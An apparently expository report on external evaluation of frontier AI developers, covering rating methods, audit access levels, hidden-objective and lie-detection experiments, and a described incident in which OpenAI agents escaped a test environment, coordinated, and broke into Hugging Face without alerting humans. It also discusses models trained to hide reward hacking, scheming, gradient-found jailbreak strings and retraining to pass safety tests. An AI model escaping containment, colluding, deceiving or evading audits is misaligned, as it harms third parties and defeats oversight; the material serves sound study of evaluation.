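Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point in SaferAI's study because each group of criteria counts for a quarter of the score. Anthropic scored 26% on identifying risks, 21% on analysing them, 41% on treating them and 49% on governance. OpenAI scored 32%, 28%, 38% and 35% on the same groups. If identifying and analysing risks each counted for 30% of the score, and the other two groups for 20% each, OpenAI would lead by 32.6% to 32.1%.

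Let *w* be the combined weight of identifying and analysing risks, split equally between them. Anthropic averages 23.5 on these two and 45 on the others, and OpenAI averages 30 and 36.5. The companies tie when

23.5*w* + 45(1 − *w*) = 30*w* + 36.5(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* = 0.57. The study used 0.50, so a small change in weights decides who comes first. xAI moves much further. It ties for eighth overall, but it would tie for fourth on identifying and analysing risks alone, and come tenth on the other two.

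Giving every indicator one point still weights subjects unequally, because a subject with more indicators counts for more. Anthropic scored 46% overall on the transparency index, but it earned at most three of the 34 points for how it built its model and at least 65% on the other 66 indicators. A rater can recalculate the ranking under several reasonable sets of weights and report the range of places each company occupies. If the order of two companies keeps changing with the weights, the rater has no good reason to rank one above the other.

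### Why unsolicited credit ratings are lower

Credit agencies also lack private information when they publish unsolicited ratings. Winnie Poon's *Are Unsolicited Credit Ratings Biased Downward?* (2003) compared requested and unsolicited S&P ratings for 265 companies in 15 countries. The unsolicited ratings were lower, even after Poon allowed for the companies' finances and the credit risk of their home countries.

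One possible reason is that raters are cautious and mark a borrower down in case the private accounts they haven't seen contain bad news. If so, borrowers with unsolicited ratings should default less often than other borrowers with the same grade. In *Rating Opaque Borrowers* (2010), Christina Bannier, Patrick Behr and André Güttler studied defaults outside the United States from 1996 to 2006 and found support for this explanation among borrowers whose finances were hard to judge from outside.

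Self-selection could also produce the gap, since a borrower that expects a poor rating has little reason to request one. Poon found that the companies that hadn't requested ratings had weaker finances, but that this didn't account for the whole gap.

A less flattering explanation is that raters use low unsolicited ratings to make companies pay. They can do this under issuer-pays, the arrangement in which the rated company buys the rating. Paolo Fulghieri, Günter Strobl and Han Xia model this mathematically in *The Economics of Solicited and Unsolicited Credit Ratings* (2014). In the model, the threat of a low unsolicited rating lets the agency charge higher fees. The low ratings are still accurate, because companies with good prospects pay and only weak ones are left with unsolicited ratings. A gap between the two kinds of rating therefore doesn't prove that the lower ones are unfair.

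AI ratings show a similar gap. The seven companies that submitted reports to the transparency index averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. On the AI Safety Index, the five companies that answered the survey all scored higher than the four that didn't, although Z.ai beat Alibaba by only 0.01. Pressure to pay is an unlikely cause, since neither project sells ratings to the companies. Missing information probably explains part of the gap, because scores on the transparency index rose when companies replied to their drafts. Self-selection may explain the rest. AI raters can't easily separate these two explanations because they have nothing like defaults to check their ratings against.

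### What private access added after Regulation FD

In October 2000, an American rule called Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", stopped listed companies from giving important information to favoured analysts and investors before the public. The rule exempted credit rating agencies, so they kept private access that stock analysts lost. *Informational Effects of Regulation FD* (Philippe Jorion, Zhu Liu and Charles Shi, 2005) compared how share prices reacted to rating changes before and after the rule. Prices reacted more strongly afterwards, to both downgrades and upgrades.

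The stronger response suggests that rating changes contained more news for investors. The agencies may not have learned anything more than before, because the same private facts would have been newer to investors once analysts no longer had them. The later period also included the dot-com crash and the collapse of Enron, which could have made investors more nervous about downgrades, but that doesn't explain the stronger response to upgrades well. Congress ended the exemption in 2010, but companies can still share information with raters who agree to keep it confidential.

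The result implies that anyone rating AI companies from public records is missing information that could change the grade. Raters can still help by collecting and comparing documents that few people have time to read, but they have no basis for assuming that the unpublished facts resemble the published ones.

### How to score silence

A rater can treat a company's silence as a gap in the evidence, a bad sign, or grounds for a lower grade.

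Treating missing evidence as a gap most accurately describes what the rater knows, but it makes the overall score harder to calculate. Suppose a rating has 20 equally weighted criteria, and a company publishes evidence on 12 and averages 70% on them. If the rater leaves out the other eight, the company scores 70%, and any company can raise its score by hiding its worst results. The rater can avoid this by reporting a range, from 42% if the company does nothing on the eight missing criteria to 82% if it does everything. This range is too wide to rank many companies, but it shows how much the public record leaves unknown.

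In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument for treating silence as a bad sign. Suppose the quality of companies' security is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and any company can prove its level for free. If all of them stay silent, readers assume they average 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Readers then assume the silent ones average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the worst have a reason to stay silent.

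But companies usually lose something by publishing. Call that loss *c*, measured in the same points, and suppose that companies below level *t* stay silent. Readers assume that silent companies average *t*/2. A company exactly at *t* does equally well whether it publishes or stays silent, so *t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*. If the loss is 10 points, only companies below 20 stay silent, and they average 10. If the loss is 40, companies as good as 80 stay silent, and the silent companies average 40, not much worse than the average of 50 for all companies.

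When a company doesn't disclose something, a rater should consider how much disclosure would harm the company. Wan and colleagues judge that companies can describe their protections against weight theft with little or no loss of security, and eight of 13 have done so. Silence from the other five is a moderately bad sign. Silence about training data is weaker evidence of bad practice, because copyright lawsuits make any answer risky. Treating silence as a bad sign also assumes that companies can prove what they publish. If readers can't check, a company with poor security can publish an impressive description too.

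SaferAI takes the third approach and gives 0% for anything a framework doesn't mention. This is right for a rating of commitments, since a company that has promised nothing has no commitment to score. It also gives companies a reason to publish. A cautious grade can make sense for a rating of practice too, if trusting a weak company would do much more harm than doubting a strong one. But such a rating scores a company with good private safeguards the same as one with none, and it can reward companies for promises they don't keep.

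xAI's latest result on the AI Safety Index shows the problem. It had answered the survey before but didn't this time, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company answered, so its silence counted against it directly. The rest of the fall could reflect missing information, worse practice or improvement elsewhere, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. Two separate scores would make the result easier to interpret: one for disclosure, in which silence earns nothing, and one for practice, with a range that widens when a company doesn't answer.

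## What each further kind of access adds

An evaluator who has tested the public product and read the published records will usually be left with claims they can't settle without more access from the developer. A request for "full access" is easy to refuse, and much of what it covers may not help. It is better to ask for the specific access that would help settle a claim, such as a way to turn off a filter, the weights, the training data, or an interview with the staff who approved the release.

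### The case against black-box audits, and a reply

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, answered them in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog, mathbabe. She accepts several of their factual claims but denies that they matter to an auditor.

Casper and colleagues start with the evaluator's need to guess which inputs matter. O'Neil replies that instead of guessing, she uses all the historical data she can get, which shows how the system treated real people. This works well for a system that makes one decision about each loan applicant, because next year's applicants will mostly resemble last year's, but historical data won't include a jailbreak that nobody has tried yet. O'Neil gets her data from companies that cooperate or from regulators that insist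 on it, so she has outside-the-box access as well as black-box access.

Evaluators with black-box access also can't see the parts of a system, such as a filter that may have produced a refusal. O'Neil agrees, but says an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and whoever fixes the problem should find out where it is. She is right for a hospital that buys the whole system, but the parts matter more if somebody could remove one. For example, if the filter produces all the refusals, someone who steals the weights gets a model that refuses nothing.

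Black-box results can mislead, too. A model may pass a test for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning, and a developer that knows the test can change the model's answers to those questions alone. O'Neil says an auditor doesn't need to care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests. That is reasonable if the tests cover the cases that will come up in use, but a developer that knows the tests would make sure the system passed them consistently.

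The remaining two reasons concern explanation and repair. Language models' accounts of their own decisions often don't match how the models reached them, and black-box results give developers little guidance on fixing a fault beyond training on the examples that failed. O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense. She also thinks an auditor who repaired systems would have a conflict of interest, because they would gain from finding faults. Someone who only has to decide whether to trust a system can do without explanations. But in some places, including the European Union, people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, and the auditor then has to check that too.

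The dispute is narrower when each kind of claim is considered separately. Both sides accept that black-box tests can prove an existence claim. O'Neil's position is strongest on rate claims about outcomes, such as how often a lender refuses women. Cen and Alur add that black-box tests work on any kind of model, because they don't depend on its inner workings. Casper and colleagues have the better case on absence claims and on causes inside the model. Even access to the weights isn't enough to establish identity, because the evaluator still has to show that the public product runs on those weights. Conduct claims need records and interviews, so Casper and colleagues also ask for outside-the-box access.

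### What an evaluator can do with the weights

With the weights, an evaluator can search for failures systematically by calculating the gradient, which shows how a small change to each part of an input would move the output towards a chosen failure. They then change the input accordingly and repeat. With language models, this can produce strings of apparent gibberish that get round the model's restrictions and that a person would be very unlikely to think of.

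Outsiders can gain some of this ability by building an attack on an open-weight model and trying it on a closed one. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. A failed attack is hard to interpret, though, because the closed model may be safer or may just be different from the open one.

An evaluator can also alter a model's activations directly instead of searching for an input that has the same effect. If the model still behaves well when the evaluator pushes its activations further than ordinary inputs would, that is better evidence that it lacks a harmful behavior than a list of refusals is.

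Access to a model's activations can also help. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adjust its answers to a user's politics. A black-box test can only compare answers, but an evaluator who can read the activations can train a classifier on them to detect whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the activations don't contain that information, the model can't be acting on it. In practice, the test will seldom give such a clear result, because a model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent it somewhere. A classifier that finds nothing may also just be too weak to detect the information.

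Retraining is probably the most useful kind of access to request when evaluators want to know what a model can do. In the sandbagging game, retraining recovered hidden abilities that prompting had failed to recover.

### When more queries are enough

Sarah Cen, who defended black-box audits with Alur, has since helped to measure what extra access is worth. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far an auditor can make up for missing access with more queries or more computing power. Their method has four steps:

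1. Take a set of models for which the researchers already know the right answer, such as how differently each one treats two groups.
2. Train a separate small network, called a probe, to work out that answer from what an auditor could see.
3. Vary three things together: the number of queries, the size of the probe (their measure of computing power), and the access. Access starts with the model's output, then adds the raw score behind the output, then the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation inside a network, beginning with the one nearest the output.
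4. Run each combination 64 times and draw curves through the combinations that do equally well. If 100 queries with little access do as well as ten queries with a lot, an auditor can trade one for the other.

In one experiment, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Internal access cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where a gap of 1 would mean that one group always got a yes and the other always a no. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This is to be expected, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can estimate without seeing any hidden layers. With 1,000 decisions for each group and approval rates near 50%, an auditor can estimate the gap to within about 4.4 percentage points. Collecting 4,000 for each group would halve that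 margin.

Queries can also find more complicated faults. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict whether patients would die or become dependent. They then made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a particular subgroup, some treated an established danger sign as protective, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could only submit data for invented patients and see the predicted risk.

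Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses involved the same model, which had the smallest reversed danger sign, so Astra found the flaw in 23 of the 24 models. A script the researchers wrote specifically to look for these kinds of flaws found all 24.

False alarms were a bigger problem. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but very small, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find at all. Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models with no planted flaw. An evaluator who uses an AI auditor should therefore treat its reports as suggestions and check each one with further queries.

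Access to the weights hardly improved Astra's description of two of the networks. Neither had a planted flaw, so the comparison doesn't show whether weights would have helped to find one. The flaws planted in other networks were large, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to report. Most importantly, the networks had only 25 inputs and returned a precise score, so Astra could change one input at a time and see how the score changed. Someone applying for a loan sees only a yes or a no, and nobody can explore a language model's possible inputs in this way.

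### Looking for hidden behaviour

Hidden behaviour in a language model is harder to find because the evaluator doesn't know what to measure. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then had four teams investigate the model without being told the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. The successful teams could use the model's weights and training data, and Goyal and colleagues note that the team that failed had only API access.

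Four teams are too few to show that access made the difference. Even if access had no effect, there was a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail would be the team with the least access. Teams also vary in skill, and all four studied the same model. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, their success doesn't show which of the two an evaluator should ask for.

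Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version slightly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. An attempt succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

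With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools all changed how the model received text, with a second AI model writing a wide range of prompts:

- Giving the model plain text to continue, outside the usual chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
- Making it write the user's side of the conversation raised success to 53.2%. The model that favoured Anthropic researchers gave itself away by inventing users who worked at Anthropic.
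- Supplying the first words of its reply raised success to 51.6%.

None of these tools needs the weights, and Sheshadri and colleagues class them all as black-box. They do need control over the format of the text, which is a modest request, but the provider of a closed model may not give ordinary customers that control.

Tools that read or altered the model's activations did less well. On the easiest group of models they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with stronger training against confession they did slightly worse than ordinary chat. One tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3% because the model often admitted to faults it didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating them. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

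The weights may be more useful than these figures suggest. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best current models, and it often failed to act on good evidence. With one model biased against AI regulation, a tool that turns activations into readable topics raised the agent's successes from one in 16 to eight in 16. The agent also couldn't retrain the models or search their training data. The 896 attempts with each tool covered only 14 behaviours, so the results are less certain than the number of attempts implies. On this evidence, an evaluator looking for hidden behaviour should ask for control over the text format first, and ask for activations only if someone on the team knows how to use them.

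### Spotting doctored answers and lies

Goyal and colleagues' other two experiments were about deception. In one, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different query, chosen so that a yes becomes a no or the reverse. The probe has to tell these swapped responses from honest ones.

The researchers scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen dishonest response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

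When the probe saw only the yes-or-no prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no matter how many queries it had or how large it was. A bare "yes" doesn't show which query produced it. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output then added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The total of about 0.69 was a large improvement, but the probe was still a weak detector on average. An auditor who has the weights can more simply run the query on their own copy and compare the answers.

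Both this experiment and the one on group gaps used tiny networks with five inputs and three hidden layers, trained on invented data. The advantage of this setup is that the researchers knew the right answer for every model. But the results are a poor guide to which layer of a commercial system an auditor should ask for, or how many queries would be enough. A developer that knew auditors would see the hidden layers might also try to fake those.

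The experiment on lies used four real language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes with an instruction to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and judged the same statement correctly without that instruction. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, and 0.98 with both the hidden layer and the larger set of transcripts. On average, adding one hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than using 30 times as much data, although for one of the models, Mistral, extra data could make up for the missing layers.

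Almost all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An evaluator who wants to build a lie detector could therefore ask for only that layer's activations, which a developer may share more readily than the weights.

The detectors worked much less well on kinds of lie that they hadn't seen in training, such as denying knowledge of a dangerous subject. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these lies. If the scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of the same width, a detector set to flag 5% of honest replies would catch about 95% of lies at an AUROC of 0.99 and about 15% at 0.67.

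Two of the models' detectors did no better than chance on one kind of lie. The probes may have learned to recognise when a model is following an instruction to deceive, rather than when it is lying. More data made detection slightly worse on average, and more access also made it worse for some kinds of lie. An evaluator who gets access to activations should therefore test any detector on several kinds of lie before relying on it.

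### Records that the finished model doesn't contain

Training data can directly show evaluators how a model came to be as it is, which they can't see from the weights alone. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets and found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse images, that others had overlooked. Knowing that a developer used an unrepresentative group of people to rate a model's answers can also help evaluators decide which biases to test for.

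Intermediate versions of a model, known as checkpoints, are another source. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine the later stages of training, when developers shape a model's behaviour. Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming model would get through final tests only if it chose its moments well and its reasoning was too obscure for evaluators to predict what it would do. Earlier checkpoints might reveal the tendency before the model learned to hide it. The proposal has three parts:

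- In a checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator tests intermediate versions, either directly or by sending tests for the developer to run. This can show when a tendency appeared.
- In a data inspection, the evaluator examines the training examples, the tasks, the scoring and the model's attempts. This can show whether training rewarded the bad behaviour, which a test on invented tasks can't.
- In a process review, the developer hands over a log of the warning signs it saw and what it did about each.

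Access to the developer's retraining log lets an evaluator see how many attempts came before a passing test result. This matters because retraining can make a model pass a safety test without fixing its fault. Suppose the test catches 90% of bad models, each retraining attempt has a 10% chance of curing the fault, and the developer retrains until a version passes. Of the versions that pass, 47% will still be bad, because 9 bad models pass for every 10 that are cured. An evaluator who sees only the final pass would think the model was probably fine.

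MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes Apollo's own comparison of checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. In one scenario that involved breaking a promise, an early version sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time and a late version did so 87% of the time. This shows that checkpoints can reveal a trend, but it isn't an example of a tendency that appears and is later hidden, since the late version showed it most strongly. Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training. It also intends to carry out these assessments, so it has an interest in their becoming standard.

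A recent investigation shows what evaluators miss without such records. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced the cheating. METR published an independent investigation the same day, but according to MINT Research, its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of that part.

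Sometimes reviewing a developer's evidence is the only practical option. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes worst-case experiments so large that few outsiders could have run them. Outside assessors instead reviewed the methods and evidence and pointed out gaps that mattered to the decision. Such a review can establish whether the reported results support the developer's conclusion, but the reviewers still depend on the developer for the results.

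### Two scales for describing access

Two papers from January 2026, both co-written by Stephen Casper, try to rank these kinds of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels by the model access, information and time the evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence a reader can have in the conclusion, including whether the company could have deceived the auditor. The two sets of levels match only roughly.

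| Access level (Charnock and colleagues) | Assurance level (Brundage and colleagues) | What the evaluator typically gets | Estimated cost | What could still go undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, limited | Queries to several versions, raw reasoning, filters that can be switched off; a few weeks | $300,000–600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | 2, moderate | Grey-box access; at assurance level 2, also staff interviews, sample logs and several months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
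| 3 | 3, high | White-box access and full internal test reports; at assurance level 3, also several years and the right to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| None | 4, very high | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The costs and the last column come from Brundage and colleagues, who call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend assurance level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027.

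Even the lowest level on either scale gives an evaluator more than a customer gets. At access level 1, the evaluator can test "helpful-only" versions and has at least 20 working days before release. In practice, evaluators have often had less than this. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Too little time makes other kinds of access less useful, since an evaluator with five days can't design new tests or read a thousand pages of internal results.

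An evaluator negotiating with a developer will find the access levels more useful, because they list specific things to request. Someone reading the finished report needs the assurance levels, which show what the auditor had to take on trust. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data in a third way, as grey-box access.

### The least access that can settle each claim

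Evaluators need more than one kind of access to check most real claims. For example, a company might say that its assistant won't help anyone build a weapon. To test the model, an evaluator could ask for a version without filters and permission to retrain it. To check whether the public gets the same model, they could ask for the full token probabilities, which would let them run a test like API-TAIL on the public service. To find out whether the company would catch someone who spread a project over several accounts, they would need its monitoring logs. If the company grants only the first request, the evaluator can report on the model but should say that the other two questions remain open.

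| Kind of claim | Least access that can settle it | When the evaluator needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Black-box: one reproducible example | A filter may be hiding the behaviour, or the ability may appear only after retraining |
| Rate | Black-box, for a stated set of requests | The claim is about real use, which requires usage logs or customers' own records |
| Absence | Black-box, if the claim gives a maximum rate and the requests it covers, and the model doesn't behave differently under test | The claim is that the model lacks an ability, which calls for retraining. No access can prove an unqualified "never" |
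| Identity | For open-weight models, black-box access and the published weights, though close relatives may pass | The model is closed, which requires token probabilities or weights from the developer, deployment records, or hardware that certifies which model ran |
| Cause | Black-box, if the cause is something in the input | The cause lies inside the model (white-box access) or in its training (data, checkpoints and logs) |
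| Conduct | Outside-the-box: records and interviews, although public documents can sometimes show that a company broke a promise | The company might falsify its records, which calls for inspections and continuous monitoring |

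## Getting access by agreement or by law

Internal records, raw reasoning and unreleased models belong to the developer. An evaluator who needs them has to reach an agreement with the developer or rely on a law that requires the developer to help. So far, evaluators have relied mostly on agreements, whose terms often determine how much the evaluators can find out.

### Why both sides keep secrets

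Developers have several reasons to refuse access. Weights are expensive to produce, and a thief with a copy could run the model without the company's filters. Training records contain trade secrets. Anthropic lists computing and training information among the things it can't share publicly, along with anything that could help malicious actors. Logs of real use contain private conversations that customers may not have agreed to share with outsiders. Evaluators also take up the time of the staff who know the system best, often just before a release or after an accident.

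A company with something to hide could give the same reasons. An evaluator can find out more by offering an arrangement that addresses the company's stated concern. If the concern is privacy, for example, the evaluator can offer to read logs on the company's own computers, with names and account details removed. If the company still refuses, privacy probably wasn't the only reason, and the evaluator can report the refusal.

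*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that research on access has often overlooked evaluators' own need for secrecy. Test questions lose much of their value if they leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to keep the questions, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company made such arrangements for outside testers who needed them. But the evaluator still has to trust that nothing leaks. If a government institute's questions describe real weapons or cyberattacks, a leak could do much more harm than spoiling a test.

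An evaluator with a copy of the weights could run the test privately, but developers rarely provide one. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a leading model's weights for this purpose.

### METR and Redwood's six days at OpenAI

On July 29, 2026, about two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail.

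The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six closely resembled questions METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI also chose the period, from June 26 to July 13.

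| | What the investigators had | What they did not have |
|---|---|---|
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged | Direct access to OpenAI's systems; they had to ask for each set of data |
| Models | Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records | The internal model that made up about 95% of the agents involved, which OpenAI had shut down |
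| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers | OpenAI's own report on the incident, until both sides published |
| Period | Almost entirely July 7 to 13 | Similar communication between agents during training since May, and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13 |
| Topics | The seven questions | The origin of the behaviour in training, the safeguards, the extent of the breach, and OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs |
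| Publication | The right to describe the scope and main terms | The final say on other non-public information, which OpenAI could redact |

OpenAI allowed the published report to quote no more than 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others. A statement on the first page says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This is useful because it tells readers whether the investigators thought a redaction mattered, even though readers can't see what was removed.

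### Checking the developer's choice of records

A developer can change an evaluation's result by choosing which records the evaluator sees, even if it alters none of them. METR and Redwood found a way to check for this kind of selection.

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and later about 200 more. It had found these by searching for signs of the break-in, so the set could easily have missed agents that played some other part. The investigators also had a copy of the message board the agents used to communicate. On the second visit, they drew 100 random messages from the board and found 15 that concerned the attack. Only three of those 15 came from agents in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

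OpenAI then provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It selected every transcript from the relevant tests that mentioned the message board. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their set. One failure in *n* trials puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 4.7/*n*, so they could be 95% confident that agents outside the set had written fewer than about 5% of the messages.

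Other evaluators can do the same whenever two sets of records cover the same events, for example by checking safety reports against the company's bug tracker, or test results against computing bills. The check would fail if someone had altered both sets. In this case OpenAI supplied both, and the agents might have tampered with the message board, because they had gained administrator access to the relevant system by the time OpenAI copied it. METR thought any tampering was unlikely to have made a material difference but couldn't rule it out.

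### What the investigation established

Hugging Face could study the break-in from its own side, but the following findings depended on OpenAI's private records:

- About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- Most were copies of an internal research model that no customer could have tested.
- Agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.
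- In a search of the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases of agents considering whether to alert a human, and none of an agent doing so.

The last finding is less certain than the others because it concerns an absence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

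The investigators couldn't establish whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI had fixed the problem. They had to rely on OpenAI for some basic facts, including its reason for starting the period on June 26. OpenAI said this was when a model first gained administrator access, and the agreement left that claim out of scope.

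### A good precedent, but how independent?

METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave outsiders access while its own investigation was still under way, shared unredacted transcripts, and invited the team back twice after they reported gaps in the data. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, repeats the phrase in a summary with the same title.

Bak-Coleman takes a much less favourable view of evaluators such as METR. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he argues that the organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum have such close financial and staffing ties to the AI industry that they aren't meaningfully independent. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he adds that the Forum's standard can't stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence an evaluator's present work.

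METR's account partly supports him. The investigators write that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their main claims and conclusions. They took no fee, though they used free computing from OpenAI worth about $400,000.

The admission is a good reason to read the report's tone and emphasis cautiously, but a weaker reason to doubt its main findings, most of which embarrass OpenAI. The investigators reached their own conclusions, but OpenAI controlled the period, the supply of data and much of what they could publish. The case is a good precedent for access, but other evaluators shouldn't copy its terms on scope and redaction if they can get better ones.

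### Safeguards that change after the test

An evaluator with good access may still test a different version from the one released. The UK AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This kind of gap can easily arise when testing goes well. For example, the evaluator finds a way round a filter, and the developer changes the filter but launches the model before anyone has tested the change. The evaluator can then report the fault and the developer's response, but not whether the response worked.

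An agreement can reserve a few days for the evaluator to retest the final version with the settings customers will get. If the developer refuses, the evaluator can repeat the most important attacks on the public product after launch, if the terms of service permit it. Until outsiders do one of these retests, the system card should describe the final safeguards as untested by outsiders, even if it names those who tested an earlier version.

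### How a double-blind evaluation works

In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator can't see the developer's weights and the developer can't see the evaluator's questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that one side previously had to take the risk of showing its secrets to the other. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes the software that Google and its partners used to avoid that risk in a pilot Google announced in August 2026.

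The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model several generations behind Google's best. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark produced by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

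The method depends on a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. Even the cloud company that runs the computer shouldn't be able to read what is inside. The chip contains secret numbers from the factory and uses them to sign a report of the software it is running. This signed report is known as an attestation. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

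1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the questions and the code that will process the answers.
2. One side rents and starts the enclave. The only special power this gives it is the ability to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side asks for an attestation. It contains hashes, short codes calculated from each layer of software, which change if anyone alters the software. Each side compares them with the hashes of the software it expects, and sends nothing unless they match.
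4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each side can upload a dummy version for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real code and secret material through an encrypted connection.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out parts that would reveal trade secrets, but the enclave checks that those parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
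7. When both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs it and sends the results to whoever they have agreed should receive them.

In the AILuminate test, AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the questions and the model's replies, and judged the replies itself. Google, by design, saw neither the questions nor the replies.

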